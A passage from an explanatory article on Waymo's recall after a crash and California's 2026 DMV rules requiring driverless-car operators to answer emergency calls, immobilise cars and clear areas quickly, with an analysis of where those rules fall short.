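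Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on November 6, six months after the crash. It filed this recall on the same day as the one for closed freeway lanes, and this one also appears to cover the whole fleet. Waymo says the update improves how its cars handle such intersections, according to The Straits Times. The company has not published test results showing how the cars now respond when an officer disappears from view.

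### California's rules on emergency commands

California approved new rules for automated cars on April 28, 2026, partly to give emergency services a dependable way to reach them. Since July 1, companies running driverless cars in the state have had to certify several things, according to California DMV:

- Staff who know the car's situation answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds.
- An officer near the car can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
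- Staff can immobilise the car, let an officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs.
- The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials.

If a car has a manual override system, police and firefighters must also be able to use it to move or immobilise the car, and the company must train them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that officers can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

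These rules would help most at a fire or police standoff that stays in one place. On a freeway, a car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a phone call is too slow to stop a car that is about to pass a patrol car. A traffic break also moves along the road, so it is hard to enclose in a fixed area.

The two-minute limit applies only to the company's command, so the cars may take longer to leave. A car stuck in a queue can't leave an area even when ordered to. In a city-wide power cut, ordering hundreds of cars to leave the same streets could make the congestion worse. Officials and companies would need to agree in advance on which cars should drive away and which should pull over.

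The rules also let the DMV restrict a company without suspending its whole permit. It can limit the number of cars, their hours, or the places, road types and weather in which they operate, and it can require a human test driver or support worker on board. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV lifts it once the company submits data showing, to the department's satisfaction, that the fault has been dealt with.

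California used this kind of power when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service, and it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Such an operating limit is crude but reliable, because a car that isn't on the freeway can't enter a closed lane or pass a police block there. It doesn't protect against similar hazards on city streets, where the May 8 crash happened.

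Waymo said in April that it was reviewing the state's new rules and appreciated the chance to help inform its approach, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Jeff Farrah, the head of the industry's trade association, welcomed a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Neither response explains how a company would meet the time limits when hundreds of its cars need help at once.

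The rules should at least produce better evidence, because companies now have to report hard braking, immobilised cars and the miles they drive. Combined with crash reports, these figures could show whether a change that prevents more collisions also makes cars brake hard or get stuck more often. To judge a particular override, the DMV would also need to know how often it activated, whether the hazard was real, and how often it failed to activate when it should have.
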